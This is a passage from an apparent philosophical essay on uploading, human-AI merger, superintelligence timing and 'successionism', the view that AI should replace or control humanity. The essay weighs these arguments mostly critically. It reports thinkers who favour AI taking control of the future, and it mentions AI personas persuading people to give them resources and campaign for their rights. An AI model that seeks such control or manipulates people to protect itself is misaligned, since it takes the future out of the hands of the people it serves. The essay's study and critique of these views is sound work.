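Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, try to supply the missing step. They suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the one we already have. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California. Among people with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep it, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

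The test applies to anyone who thinks it would be bad, on the whole, to raise average intelligence. If she thinks it would also be bad to lower it, she is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few of the levels that average intelligence could have had can be optimal in this way, so she needs a reason for thinking that ours is one of them.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a poisoned water supply. To put figures on it, suppose that average ability is 100 and that a chemical nobody can remove from the water will lower it to 90. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 10. People should surely take it, and ability stays at 100. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and ability will rise to 110 unless somebody intervenes. It would be absurd to add more poison to the water to prevent the rise. If 110 is no worse than 100 in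 that case, it is hard to see why it would be worse now, when the water is clean and the same therapy would raise ability to 110.

People can sometimes meet the challenge. It makes sense to leave height alone, for example, because if everyone grew four inches taller, we would have to rebuild doorways and cars and would gain nothing obvious in return. The philosopher Michael Sandel thinks parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they already have, so he can oppose giving them more without any sign of bias. Kass's council on bioethics was in a more awkward position. It worried that longer lives might be worse, but said that it would not shorten the present lifespan and did not consider that lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council needs to give an argument for keeping the lifespan as it is.

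The test is a good one for modest changes, and opponents of enhancement should take it. Clarke (2016) argues that it is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors think, and two of their own footnotes support him. In one, they admit that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test is therefore strongest against people who reject moderate enhancement, which Agar accepts, and weakest against those who reject only radical enhancement. The other footnote is about equality. If a person of average standing becomes much better or worse off than his neighbours, society becomes less equal, so equality is greatest when he stays where he is. Fukuyama, whose main fear is for equal standing, therefore has a reason to resist change in both directions. The story of the water supply avoids this difficulty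 because everyone gets the therapy.

Bostrom and Ord also suggest repeating the story, with one poison following another, each with its own therapy and recovery, until people are far cleverer than today. Bostrom and Ord then ask at what point anyone ought to have objected. That is hard to answer, but a series of steps can lead somewhere we would have refused to go all at once, even if no single step was a mistake. In another of their examples, a tribe of *Australopithecus* debates whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could never have foreseen literature, humour or poetry, but no australopithecines are left to enjoy them. Whether the tribe would have gained anything depends on whether we count as its continuation or its replacement, and people who merge with machines would face the same uncertainty.

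### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Kurzweil has no doubt that the merged beings would be us. He writes that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine. "It won't be us versus AI," he says in TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, where he expects merging to make people a million times smarter. He told Science Friday that our awareness would then include what happens in the cloud as well as in our own brains. When critics say that something human would be lost, he answers that they are picturing today's machines, and that later ones will surpass the best human traits in subtlety. He thinks we are human because our species always tries to extend its reach. But a being could fit that description after almost any change, so it offers little reassurance that a particular person has survived.

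The usual argument for survival proceeds by small steps:

1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with an electronic part that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Your other neurons receive the same signals as before, so you talk and act as before. You are surely still there.
2. The surgeon replaces another neuron, and then another. Each replacement changes as little as the first one did.
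3. If you ceased to exist somewhere along the way, a single neuron must have made the difference between your being there and not being there, which seems absurd.
4. So you are still there when the last neuron has gone, and your mind now runs on electronics.

The third step has the same weakness as the reasoning in the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet if you keep going there is eventually no heap left. A person might likewise fade out gradually, without any single neuron being decisive. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that this would be very strange, because you would be thinking clearly and yet be badly wrong about your own mind. Halfway through, your experience of a bright red apple would have dimmed to a dull pink, but you would still insist that you saw bright red, because your behaviour had not changed.

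Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks something like that could happen. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease, in which patients often discover what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do easily. If electronic parts do not think, a person who received more and more of them would be losing her mind in the same way, but nothing would alert her because she would never fail at anything. Chalmers makes this outcome look unlikely but cannot rule it out, because nobody knows why any physical process comes with experience.

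Kurzweil states the difficulty as well as any of his critics. In *Who am I?* (2002), he imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and builds an exact copy. In the morning he is told that he now exists in a more durable form and his old body is no longer needed. He would object, because the copy is somebody else. He reasons that if copying him and then destroying the original would be the end of him, gradual replacement must be too, since it also leaves only the new body. Yet the material in his body is naturally replaced all the time. *This is your brain on neural implants* reports that cells in the lining of the small intestine last about a week, and that although neurons persist, their molecules turn over within a month. Kurzweil leaves the puzzle open.

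Natural turnover shows that a person can survive the loss of every molecule she is made of. But the body replaces each molecule with another of the same kind, in a cell that goes on living, so turnover tells us little about whether she would survive having her cells replaced with microchips. To conclude that she would, Kurzweil needs the functionalist view that a mind depends only on what its parts do.

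Not every transhumanist accepts the conclusion. IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* says that copying the mind to a computer and then killing the body would be almost the most counterproductive thing a person who wants to go on existing could do, "short of old-fashioned suicide". It recommends repairing the body or adding artificial parts to it instead. The New Atlantis reports that the transhumanist philosopher Patrick Hopkins thinks uploading won't work.

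### Agar's wager

Agar doesn't try to settle whether an upload would be conscious. He argues that a sensible person would refuse to upload as long as there is real doubt. The doubt comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following an English rule book. His answers are perfect, but he understands no Chinese. Searle thinks that computers, too, handle symbols without understanding them, however clever the results. Agar sets out the choice as a bet, modelled on Pascal's wager about the existence of God:

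| | Computers can be conscious | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your brain | You live, with moderate enhancements | You live, with moderate enhancements |
| Upload and destroy your brain | You live, with far greater powers | You are dead, and a machine has replaced you |

Unlike Pascal, Agar does not promise an infinite reward, so the odds matter. If death counts as 0 and a long life with one's own brain counts as 1, someone who is 80 per cent sure that uploading works should prefer it only if they value uploaded life at more than 1.25, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Agar thinks a doubt of 20 per cent, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. He must therefore show that this person would not value life with a mind millions of times faster at over a quarter more than a long life with their own brain.

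Agar has a fairly good case against uploading. Most of us would rather have one chance in ten of winning a million dollars than one in a thousand of winning a hundred million, although the average payout is the same, because the first million buys most of what we want. Agar expects that by the time anyone can upload, medicine will already offer very long and healthy lives, which will satisfy most of people's desires. Uploading might even make things worse by their present standards. For example, a mother might still be able to protect her children but no longer want to.

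The wager is weaker when the doubt is small or the life at stake is short. Someone who is 99 per cent confident needs a gain of only about 1 per cent. A man dying of cancer has almost nothing to lose, and Agar concedes that he might reasonably upload. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose reply IEET summarizes, objects that Agar's principle of choice gives people no way to decide, though he does not claim that uploading would be rational. As the figures above show, the wager can settle the choice once a person has decided how much she doubts and how much she would gain, but she has no good way to work out either.

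She also could not learn much from people who had uploaded before her. Uploads would insist that they were conscious, and Kurzweil expects them to be very convincing. But a machine that had lost all conscious experience would say the same thing, and it would not be lying. Kurzweil himself told Lanier that objective measurement cannot settle questions about consciousness.

Agar advises people to let electronics take over only peripheral work, such as processing visual information, and to keep the parts of the brain they consider essential to conscious thought. That avoids most of the risk of dying, but it also leaves a slow biological brain attached to a constantly improving machine, and people may wonder what the brain would still be for.

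### What a person adds to a stronger partner

Kurzweil writes that by the end of this century, the nonbiological part of our intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than an unaided human mind. If so, a brain would add about as much to the whole as a bag of sugar adds to the mass of the Earth. People could then be part of the most intelligent beings in existence without affecting what those beings thought. Chess players have worked with computers stronger than themselves for two decades, and their experience gives some idea of how this might go.

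After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov introduced "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), he argued that such a team often played better than a top grandmaster or a computer alone. Early results supported him. Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes eight tournaments from 2005 to 2008 that were open to people, programs and centaurs. Centaurs consistently came first, although the programs were already stronger than any human. The human had the final say in these teams, and players said it was important to know where their program was weak.

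Shoresh and Loewenstein then simulated such teams. A program called Maia, which had learned only from human games and plays like a strong amateur, stood in for the human. Its partner, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one. The opponent was an ordinary chess engine, and a draw counted as half a win. Alone, Maia scored 40 per cent and Leela 35 per cent. Together they scored 50 per cent with a very strong chess engine as manager, and 54 per cent with a manager that had learned from experience which partner's move to pick in which position.

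The partners in that test were about equally strong. When Shoresh and Loewenstein left Maia as it was and made Leela stronger, the benefit shrank. Once the gap was wide, the team did no better under either manager than Leela did alone. An ideal manager, which could look ahead to see how both partners and the opponent would play, still benefited from Maia, mainly by following its advice only rarely. So the weaker partner was useful in a few important positions, but nobody could tell which ones without that foresight. Maia only imitates an amateur, and a grandmaster might have stayed useful for longer as Leela improved.

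In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may legally use engines, people kept up with the engines for a long time. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, describes the end of that period in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In a 2017 game he surprised the Russian champion with a move that humans and machines had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Then engines based on neural networks arrived. Edwards had won an invitational tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. He took the world title with a margin of two, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win.

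The high number of draws does not prove that people contribute nothing. Two perfect players would probably draw every game, so draws can hide differences in skill when everyone is close to perfect. A better test would be to have Edwards and his engines play a beginner using the same engines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) reviews evidence that chess skill now predicts results less well, while skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines has become more important. People still contribute, mostly by preparing the engines before the game starts.

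This offers some comfort to people who use machines, but less to people who hope to merge with them. A chess player who sets up an engine is separate from it, and can compare it with another engine or switch it off. Someone whose thinking took place mostly in a machine would have to judge the machine with the small part of her thinking that remained outside it, or let the machine evaluate itself. She could keep the final say, as the centaur players did, but she would probably be making a mistake each time she overruled the machine. To keep any real authority, she would therefore have to accept doing worse than her rivals.

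### Whether people could refuse

Kurzweil describes merging as an extension of our powers that people will want. But even if nobody is forced to merge, those who refuse may be at a disadvantage, just as a correspondence chess player who refuses to use an engine will lose to those who use one. Agar sees little chance of a stable social bargain between uploaded minds and people who stay mostly biological, whom he calls by Kurzweil's term, "mostly original substrate humans". The uploaded minds' powers would grow faster and faster, while those of the mostly biological people would stay about the same. Agar allows that Hughes's democratic defence of gradual enhancement might succeed if the gap between the enhanced and everyone else were moderate and fairly constant.

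A choice can be free even if refusing has serious consequences. A violinist who stops practising will lose her place in the orchestra, but we don't say she practises under duress. Merger is different because it could end a person's consciousness and cannot be undone. Suppose hospitals come to hire only surgeons who have replaced most of their brains. A surgeon who thinks the operation has a one in five chance of ending her consciousness must either accept that risk or give up her profession. If she accepts, her consent counts for much less than that of someone who could have gone on working as before.

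Governments could make refusal easier by guaranteeing people who stay biological an income and a full vote, and by forbidding employers to require irreversible implants. Such laws would protect people's livelihoods and much of their freedom, but not their rank. They would need the support of voters and officials who had not yet merged, or of merged ones who remembered why the laws existed.

### Friendly AI and the call to halt

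Some singularitarians accept most of the critics' warnings but keep their goal. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky asked how programmers could give a self-improving machine benevolent goals that it would keep as it rewrote itself. Good had simply hoped the machine would be docile, but Yudkowsky thought obedience was the wrong aim, since a machine that carried out foolish orders perfectly could do terrible harm.

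In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should instead follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He illustrated the idea with a person who wants a diamond and picks box A because he thinks it is there. If the diamond is really in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. The machine would similarly work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

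The proposal has an advantage over a list of rules, because it would not freeze the moral beliefs of its programmers. But it is far from clear that our improved wishes would have much in common. Leo XIV and Max More might still disagree about death after a thousand years of reflection. Agar's worry about enhancement also applies to extrapolation, since a much wiser version of a woman may no longer care about the things she cares about now, and she may see no reason to take orders from it. Nobody could check the calculation, since only the machine could do it. Humans would lose their authority, as they would under any kindly ruler, even though the machine would act on their values.

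Yudkowsky now calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, according to Bostrom's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. The ban would be a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom, who disagrees with the two, notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition.

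This is the most cautious version of the idea that humans should become superior themselves, because people would improve first and build the machines only once they were clever enough to do so safely. It also revives Habermas's objection to parents choosing a child's traits to suit a plan, which in this case would be a plan to save the world.

### How soon superintelligence should come

Bostrom thinks such a long delay would be a mistake for the people now alive. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies" is, he writes, just as true as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that it kills everybody at once, building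 it now raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

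where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Suppose that the risk falls by a tenth every year. If it starts at 50 per cent, people should wait a little over nine years, and if it starts at 20 per cent, about eight months. In both cases they should go ahead when the risk of universal death is still about 19 per cent. More elaborate versions take account of how much researchers could learn from a finished system. These often favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

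Bostrom's models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only the length and quality of life of people who already exist, not future generations. When he introduced the paper online, he stressed that choosing the best date would require weighing other important factors. A reply to critics under the paper accepts that people also care about things the calculation ignores, such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he shares Kurzweil's worries about enforcing a ban. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and so has fewer years to lose than most people, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

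Bostrom notes that one can also read the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a machine certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years would give an average of 42 years. Since that is more than 40, building the machine is the better choice under the simple model, but hardly anyone would agree. The comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's consent. A man with heart disease may choose a dangerous operation for himself, but not for everyone else in the hospital. Whoever launched a superintelligence would be choosing for more than eight billion people, many of whom would rather live out their 40 years.

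This calculation does not involve uploading. The people who live for 1,400 years could have ordinary brains in rejuvenated bodies, so Agar's wager does not apply to them. But something much more intelligent than they are would be keeping them healthy, so they would not be the superior beings.

### Purpose without work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024) Bostrom asks what such people would do all day. He assumes that machines are safe, society is just and nobody lacks anything. People could then replace paid work fairly easily with hobbies, sport and family life. The deeper problem is that machines could also serve the purpose of most of these activities better than people could. There is less reason to go to the gym if a pill keeps you fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge in your head. A robot might even look after a child more patiently than a devoted father could.

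Bostrom answers that people could alter their own minds so that they were never bored and took intense pleasure in being alive. They could also have richer experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. He adds that some purposes depend on who carries them out. For example, if a woman has promised her dying friend that she will tend his garden, a robot that tends it better does not keep her promise.

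Kass would no doubt compare people with altered minds to his "contented cow". The promise is a better answer because it needs neither a drug nor a game, and it gives the woman a reason to act even though she is the worse gardener. People could still have such purposes after losing their rank, because these purposes come from what particular people owe to and want from one another. They would have fewer of them if they came to prefer the machines' company. A child who wants her father to read the bedtime story gives him something only he can do, and he loses it if she asks for the robot instead.

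## The defence that replacement by better minds would be good

In Bostrom's timing calculation, people live for 1,400 years in the care of minds far superior to their own. Some thinkers would not mind if people disappeared and only the superior minds remained. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism.

Successionism covers two views. Control successionists think that AI should control the future in our place, acting on its own judgement. Experiential successionists think that a universe where all humans and animals had died and only machines had experiences could be as good as ours or better. People who hope for a benevolent AI ruler hold only the first view, since they want humans to survive and be happy.

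Even opponents of control successionism can accept a mild version of it. Today we can build large institutions only by organising people into bureaucracies, and incorruptible machines might make better ones possible. Williams reports that the full version, handing over control, is a mainstream idea among effective altruists, but some leading alignment researchers reject it. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike denies that there is a "silent consensus" in its favour. Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of them, though he thinks we will fail on our present course.

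Experiential successionism asks people to give up far more, and its supporters accordingly make larger claims about what the world would gain.

### Mind children and worthy successors

Moravec wrote that he was "not as alarmed as many" by the prospect, since he considered the machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes the remark in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and reward, also compares AI to our children. He says we guide and teach them, but they grow into their own beings, and AI will be no different. In 2023 he said that AI might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He later told a journalist that biological extinction was not the point, because our understanding and consciousness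 could go on "without meat humans".

Being replaced by machines differs from being surpassed by one's children. People can see that a child laughs and is afraid, and her neighbours don't have to die out to make room for her. A company that builds a machine heir for the whole species also makes a choice on behalf of people who never wanted one. The comparison with children is still attractive because good parents are glad when their children surpass them, and even Kass, a critic of these ideas, thought that the old should make way for the young.

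Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly made a harsher argument in 2015, when he accused Musk of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species, because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Sigal Samuel retells the story in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Musk sided with humans at the time, long before his post about the biological bootloader.

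Samuel's main subject is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy attended. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

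In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the large AI companies told Samuel that he would not mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. This is a much weaker consolation than Faggella's, because AIs could preserve what humans wrote without being conscious.

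Some of the guests wanted to merge with AI themselves, and Torres complains that the label "successionist" hides such people.

### From more value to no people

Successionists rarely set their argument out in order, but it runs roughly like this:

1. What makes a world good is something like experience, intelligence or complexity, and it is just as good in a machine as in an animal.
2. Machines could have far more of it than people, or a better kind.
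3. So anyone who still prefers a world of people is merely favouring their own kind, as a racist does.
4. A world in which machines had replaced people would therefore be better.
5. We should let that happen, or help to bring it about.

There is a strong case for the first premise. A dog's pain is bad even though the dog isn't human, and if a machine could suffer, it would be hard to explain why its suffering wouldn't matter just because it was made of silicon. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries give some support to the second premise. Machines might also behave better than we do. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* raises the possibility that a world under nonhuman minds would contain less cruelty and waste.

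But the third step uses the charge of prejudice for a different purpose. People who campaigned against racism and cruelty to animals wanted to add to the claims society already recognized. They asked a white man to count a black man's interests as equal to his own, and nobody inferred that the white man should cease to exist if a black man would make better use of his house. Their principle gives a sentient machine a claim on us without cancelling the claims we already have.

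The fourth step has a similar gap. If machines would have wonderful lives, that is a reason to create them, but not in itself a reason for anyone else to disappear. Like Torres's posthumans, machines could leave us the Earth's share of sunlight and still have nearly everything. A strict maximizer would reply, correctly, that even this small share could support a vast number of digital minds. But then the case for replacing people, unlike the case for creating machine minds, depends on a rule against leaving people anything that someone else could use better, and under that rule most of what we do for the old and the ill would be wrong.

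Disparaging humanity can also undermine the successionist case. Faggella has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, and others dwell on human cruelty. David Benatar, a philosopher discussed in The Atlantic, thinks the disappearance of human beings will be no loss and sees nothing special about a world that contains moral agents. If he is right, an empty planet would be acceptable, and nobody has any reason to build a successor. A successionist must reply that it matters whether there are minds to experience the universe, but that is also a reason to keep human beings, who already have such minds.

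Kulveit observes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, but then act as if they had defended the much bolder claim that the succession we are likely to get if nobody prevents it would be good. Market competition does not select machines for how deeply they feel joy. Someone could accept all of Faggella's speech about the flame and still conclude that companies should stop racing, because a race is a bad way to choose a successor.

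### Complexity, entropy and intelligence at their maximum

Anyone who wants to replace people with something better needs to know what "better" means. Enthusiasts in San Francisco often name complexity, arguing that brains, societies and most things we love are complicated. One opponent of successionism tests such answers by asking what the world would be like if it had as much of the chosen quality as possible.

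Complexity fails this test because a universe that maximized it would be noise. The standard mathematical measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. A million zeros have very little complexity, because a short program can print them all. The text of a novel has more, and a million coin tosses almost certainly have the most, since there is usually no way to describe them except by listing them. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten binary digits, so the most complex strings are the typical random ones.

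Entropy, a measure of disorder, is greatest when everything has dispersed into a uniform gas. Its opposite, "negentropy", is greatest when everything is a motionless crystal at absolute zero. A defender might look for a quantity that is low in both states. One candidate is "logical depth", which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1988. It measures roughly how long a computer takes to produce an object from its shortest description. Random strings and repetitive ones both have low logical depth. But the result of a very long, pointless calculation has high logical depth, so this measure doesn't pick out what we care about either.

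Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, bases his goals on physics. He argues that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns more of it into entropy, and that we should help this process along. Vox quotes him as having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if he is right about the physics, a natural tendency doesn't give anyone a duty to advance it. And if this tendency is as strong as he thinks, it would need little help from us.

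Intelligence sounds more promising, though the same opponent suspects that it survives only because nobody can define it exactly. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an exact definition in 2007. They measured an agent's intelligence by the average reward it could earn across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. A score on this measure doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything, so a machine could be, in Vallor's phrase, dark inside and still score near the maximum.

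A sympathetic reader takes Faggella's own term, "potentia", to mean a growing richness of life that respects human individuality. On this reading, Faggella is asking what sort of process should govern the future, without assuming that machines must replace us. That position would be much more acceptable, but it is hardly successionism, and it fits poorly with the speech in New York.

Experience does best on the test. Its maximum might be a universe packed with identical moments of bliss, which many people find repellent but some utilitarians are willing to accept. Experience also explains the appeal of the other candidates. A mathematician who delights in a proof has good evidence that it is valuable for a mind to contemplate proofs, but no evidence that proofs would be worth anything in a universe with nobody in it.

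### The forest successionist

The same opponent tells a parable to show what can go wrong even when we know roughly what we like. A man walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist" and, when asked, says he enjoys the smell, the variety, the insects and the rustling in the wind. The successionist offers to replace the trees with plastic plants and drones that have all those properties to a higher degree, and calls the man a backward hominid for hesitating. The man is right to hesitate, because he could never list everything he enjoys about the forest, and whatever he left out would be missing from the new one. Love and happiness are harder to specify than forests, so a machine that increased only the properties we had written down might destroy what made them worth having.

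Several readers thought the parable unfair. One pointed out that nobody would call a plastic forest better, and described what a better one might be like. Its trees would be as large as redwoods and would grow handholds for climbers. Soil would collect on the high branches, and worms and plants would live their whole lives there. Glowing mushrooms would light the paths, there would be no ticks or mosquitoes, and the wolves and bears would never attack anyone. Today's forests are also no longer in their natural state. Loggers have felled 96 per cent of the old-growth redwood forest on the American West Coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut in the East. The reader argued that if we would welcome the sudden return of the old forests, we can't object to sudden replacement as such.

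This is a good reply. The parable's plastic plants are a bad successor, but that doesn't rule out a good one. Yet the reader added that although he would be delighted if the superforest existed somewhere, he would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, because there is value in variety. That is an argument for creating new minds alongside the old ones, and successionists still have to justify replacing the old ones.

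When we replace a forest, the people who walk in it also survive, and they can replant the old kind of tree if the new ones disappoint them. If machines replaced humanity, the people who could have noticed that something was missing would be gone. Neither side makes much of this difference. People, unlike trees, can also have opinions about being replaced.

### Attachment to our own line

The parable recommends a certain territoriality. People may defend their place in the universe and hope that their grandchildren will have one, without having to prove that this is optimal or apologize for being made of carbon.

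Another reader found this baffling. He wanted to go on living himself but didn't care about his "line of existence". He thought human beings 10,000 years from now would be no more like him, in the ways that matter to him, than a civilization of machines, so he saw no reason to call the first group "us" and the second "them". When somebody asked whether he would toss a coin to decide between having a baby and having a robot, he replied that he planned to have no children and preferred to work on other things, including robots. He didn't think present robots were superior to babies or had any experiences.

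He is right that shared ancestry becomes a weak reason over 10,000 years. But a succession within the next few decades would affect people alive now and the children and grandchildren they already know or hope for. A grandmother can want her grandson to grow up without holding any theory about lineage.

The reader who described the superforest thought that territoriality defeats itself, because if everyone may pursue what they want without justifying it, the founders of AI companies may build their machines, and the machines may then take the universe. That would follow if territoriality meant that anybody may do anything, but a right to keep one's own home doesn't include a right to take someone else's, and people apply that distinction every day. The reader's better point was that machines could gradually displace people by outbidding them, without violating anyone's property rights, so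 a rule against aggression would not be enough protection.

Samuel offers a different reason for taking our own side. Successionists ask us to make way for a more valuable species, but she thinks value is always value *to* someone, and we are valuable to ourselves. Successionists can answer that the machines would be valuable to themselves too, which is true. But the machines don't exist yet, so nobody would be deprived of a life if we never built them, whereas eight billion people would lose theirs if we were replaced. Her argument is therefore more effective against a plan to create our replacements than against the claims of conscious machines that already existed and needed something from us.

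### What we would need to know about machine minds

The torch argument works only if the machines that replace us are conscious. To compare a machine future with a human one, we need to know whether such machines have experiences at all and whether those experiences are good, since a universe full of suffering would be far worse than an empty one. We would also need some reason to expect the machines to stay conscious. They would be redesigning themselves, perhaps under heavy competition, and might get rid of feeling if it turned out to waste energy.

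What AIs say about their own consciousness is little help in deciding whether they are conscious. Kulveit describes selection pressures that push their statements in opposite directions. Without moderation, the AI personas that spread are those that persuade people to protect them by claiming to be conscious, but AI companies often instruct their products to deny it. Either statement can therefore be explained without assuming that the AI is reporting the results of introspection. Kulveit adds that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older and much weaker model, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, which shows progress in persuasion but not in philosophy.

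Successionists can reply that we often act under uncertainty. If machine lives could be millions of times better than ours, even a modest chance that they are conscious might seem worth taking. A small calculation shows what this reply leaves out. Count the human future as 1. Suppose the machine future would be worth *V* if the machines' lives were good, −*V* if they were bad, and nothing if they felt nothing. Let *p* be the probability that they would be good and *q* the probability that they would be bad. Replacing people now has an expected value of (*p* − *q*)*V*. Suppose people could instead take a century to find out, and would step aside only if the answer were good. If waiting costs a share *d* of the machine future, its expected value is *p*(1 − *d*)*V* + (1 − *p*). Waiting is better by

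(*q* − *pd*)*V* + (1 − *p*)

which is positive for every *V*, however enormous, as long as *q* is at least *pd*. A century is a ten-millionth of a billion years. If *p* is one half, waiting wins whenever there is more than one chance in twenty million that the machines would suffer. Nobody knows nearly enough about consciousness to put the chance that low.

This doesn't answer a reader of Kulveit's essay, who argued that humans are likely to discover a cheap way to destroy themselves before long, with or without AI. A powerful AI would be much better at surviving, so without one there may soon be no intelligence left in the solar system. If there is a one in ten chance that we perish during the century of waiting and leave nothing behind, *d* rises to about a tenth, and the chance of machine suffering must exceed 5 per cent before waiting is certain to be the better choice. This is a serious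 argument, but it supports keeping a machine in reserve in case we die, rather than arranging for us to die. It also doesn't help if the surviving machine feels nothing, or if a century of research leaves us as ignorant as we are now.

Kulveit would instead use the time to make people wiser. He thinks they could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity should decide whether to hand anything over. Another reader called this unrealistic because machines improve much faster than people do, and noted that the world still has plenty of wars eighty years after the founding of the United Nations. He may be right about the pace, in which case we are likely to have successors before we understand them. That would give us more reason to fear a succession, but no more reason to think it good.

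### Why the view spreads

Most of Kulveit's essay asks why successionism appeals to people, not whether it is true. He thinks it relieves mental discomfort. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end badly, yet they also want to see themselves as heroes. They find it sad to think of becoming obsolete and dreadful to think of extinction. They want to be on the winning side, and centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better. The belief that AI replacing us would be a triumph resolves all these conflicts at once, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes with history on their side and a good future ahead.

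The ideas needed for such a story already existed. Kulveit lists misanthropy, the widening of moral concern from race to species, theories about the arc of history, and the Italian Futurists' worship of speed and strength. He expects people to keep combining them until some combination spreads. By his account, the story should appeal most to those who work closest to advanced AI. The guest list in New York fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with the possibility that people in the laboratories simply take powerful machines more seriously than others do.

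Kulveit's critics made two good points. One said that many successionists have never felt the dread that their belief supposedly relieves. Another complained that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write nearly the same essay about people who fear AI. Believing that doom is almost certain can also be comforting, since more bad news can't make the outlook much worse and one's own failures hardly matter. Kulveit agreed that beliefs in doom raised similar concerns, and said he had been collecting notes on them.

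Kulveit's explanation, if correct, makes successionism's popularity poor evidence for it, because people under that kind of pressure would adopt the view whether or not it was true. Kulveit knows this doesn't show that the view is false, and he puts his objections to the view itself in an appendix. The most important objection is about legitimacy. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists would mainly have to rely on force or trickery to deny them that.

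### People who refuse

There is some recent evidence of what people want. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, presents a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 people, whom the firm selected to represent American adults. It asked them about futures that AI companies describe as success, not about catastrophes. By Teslo's account, the results were:

| Position | Share of US adults |
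|---|---|
| Are against giving AI legal rights | 72% |
| Think people should make every major decision | 68% |
| Have a negative opinion of a future that AI runs | 67% |
| Are against a future in which nobody works | 65% |
| Would not want to live under a superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would halt AI's progress if a button could do it | 58% |
| Want the world to have no superintelligent AI agents | 45% |

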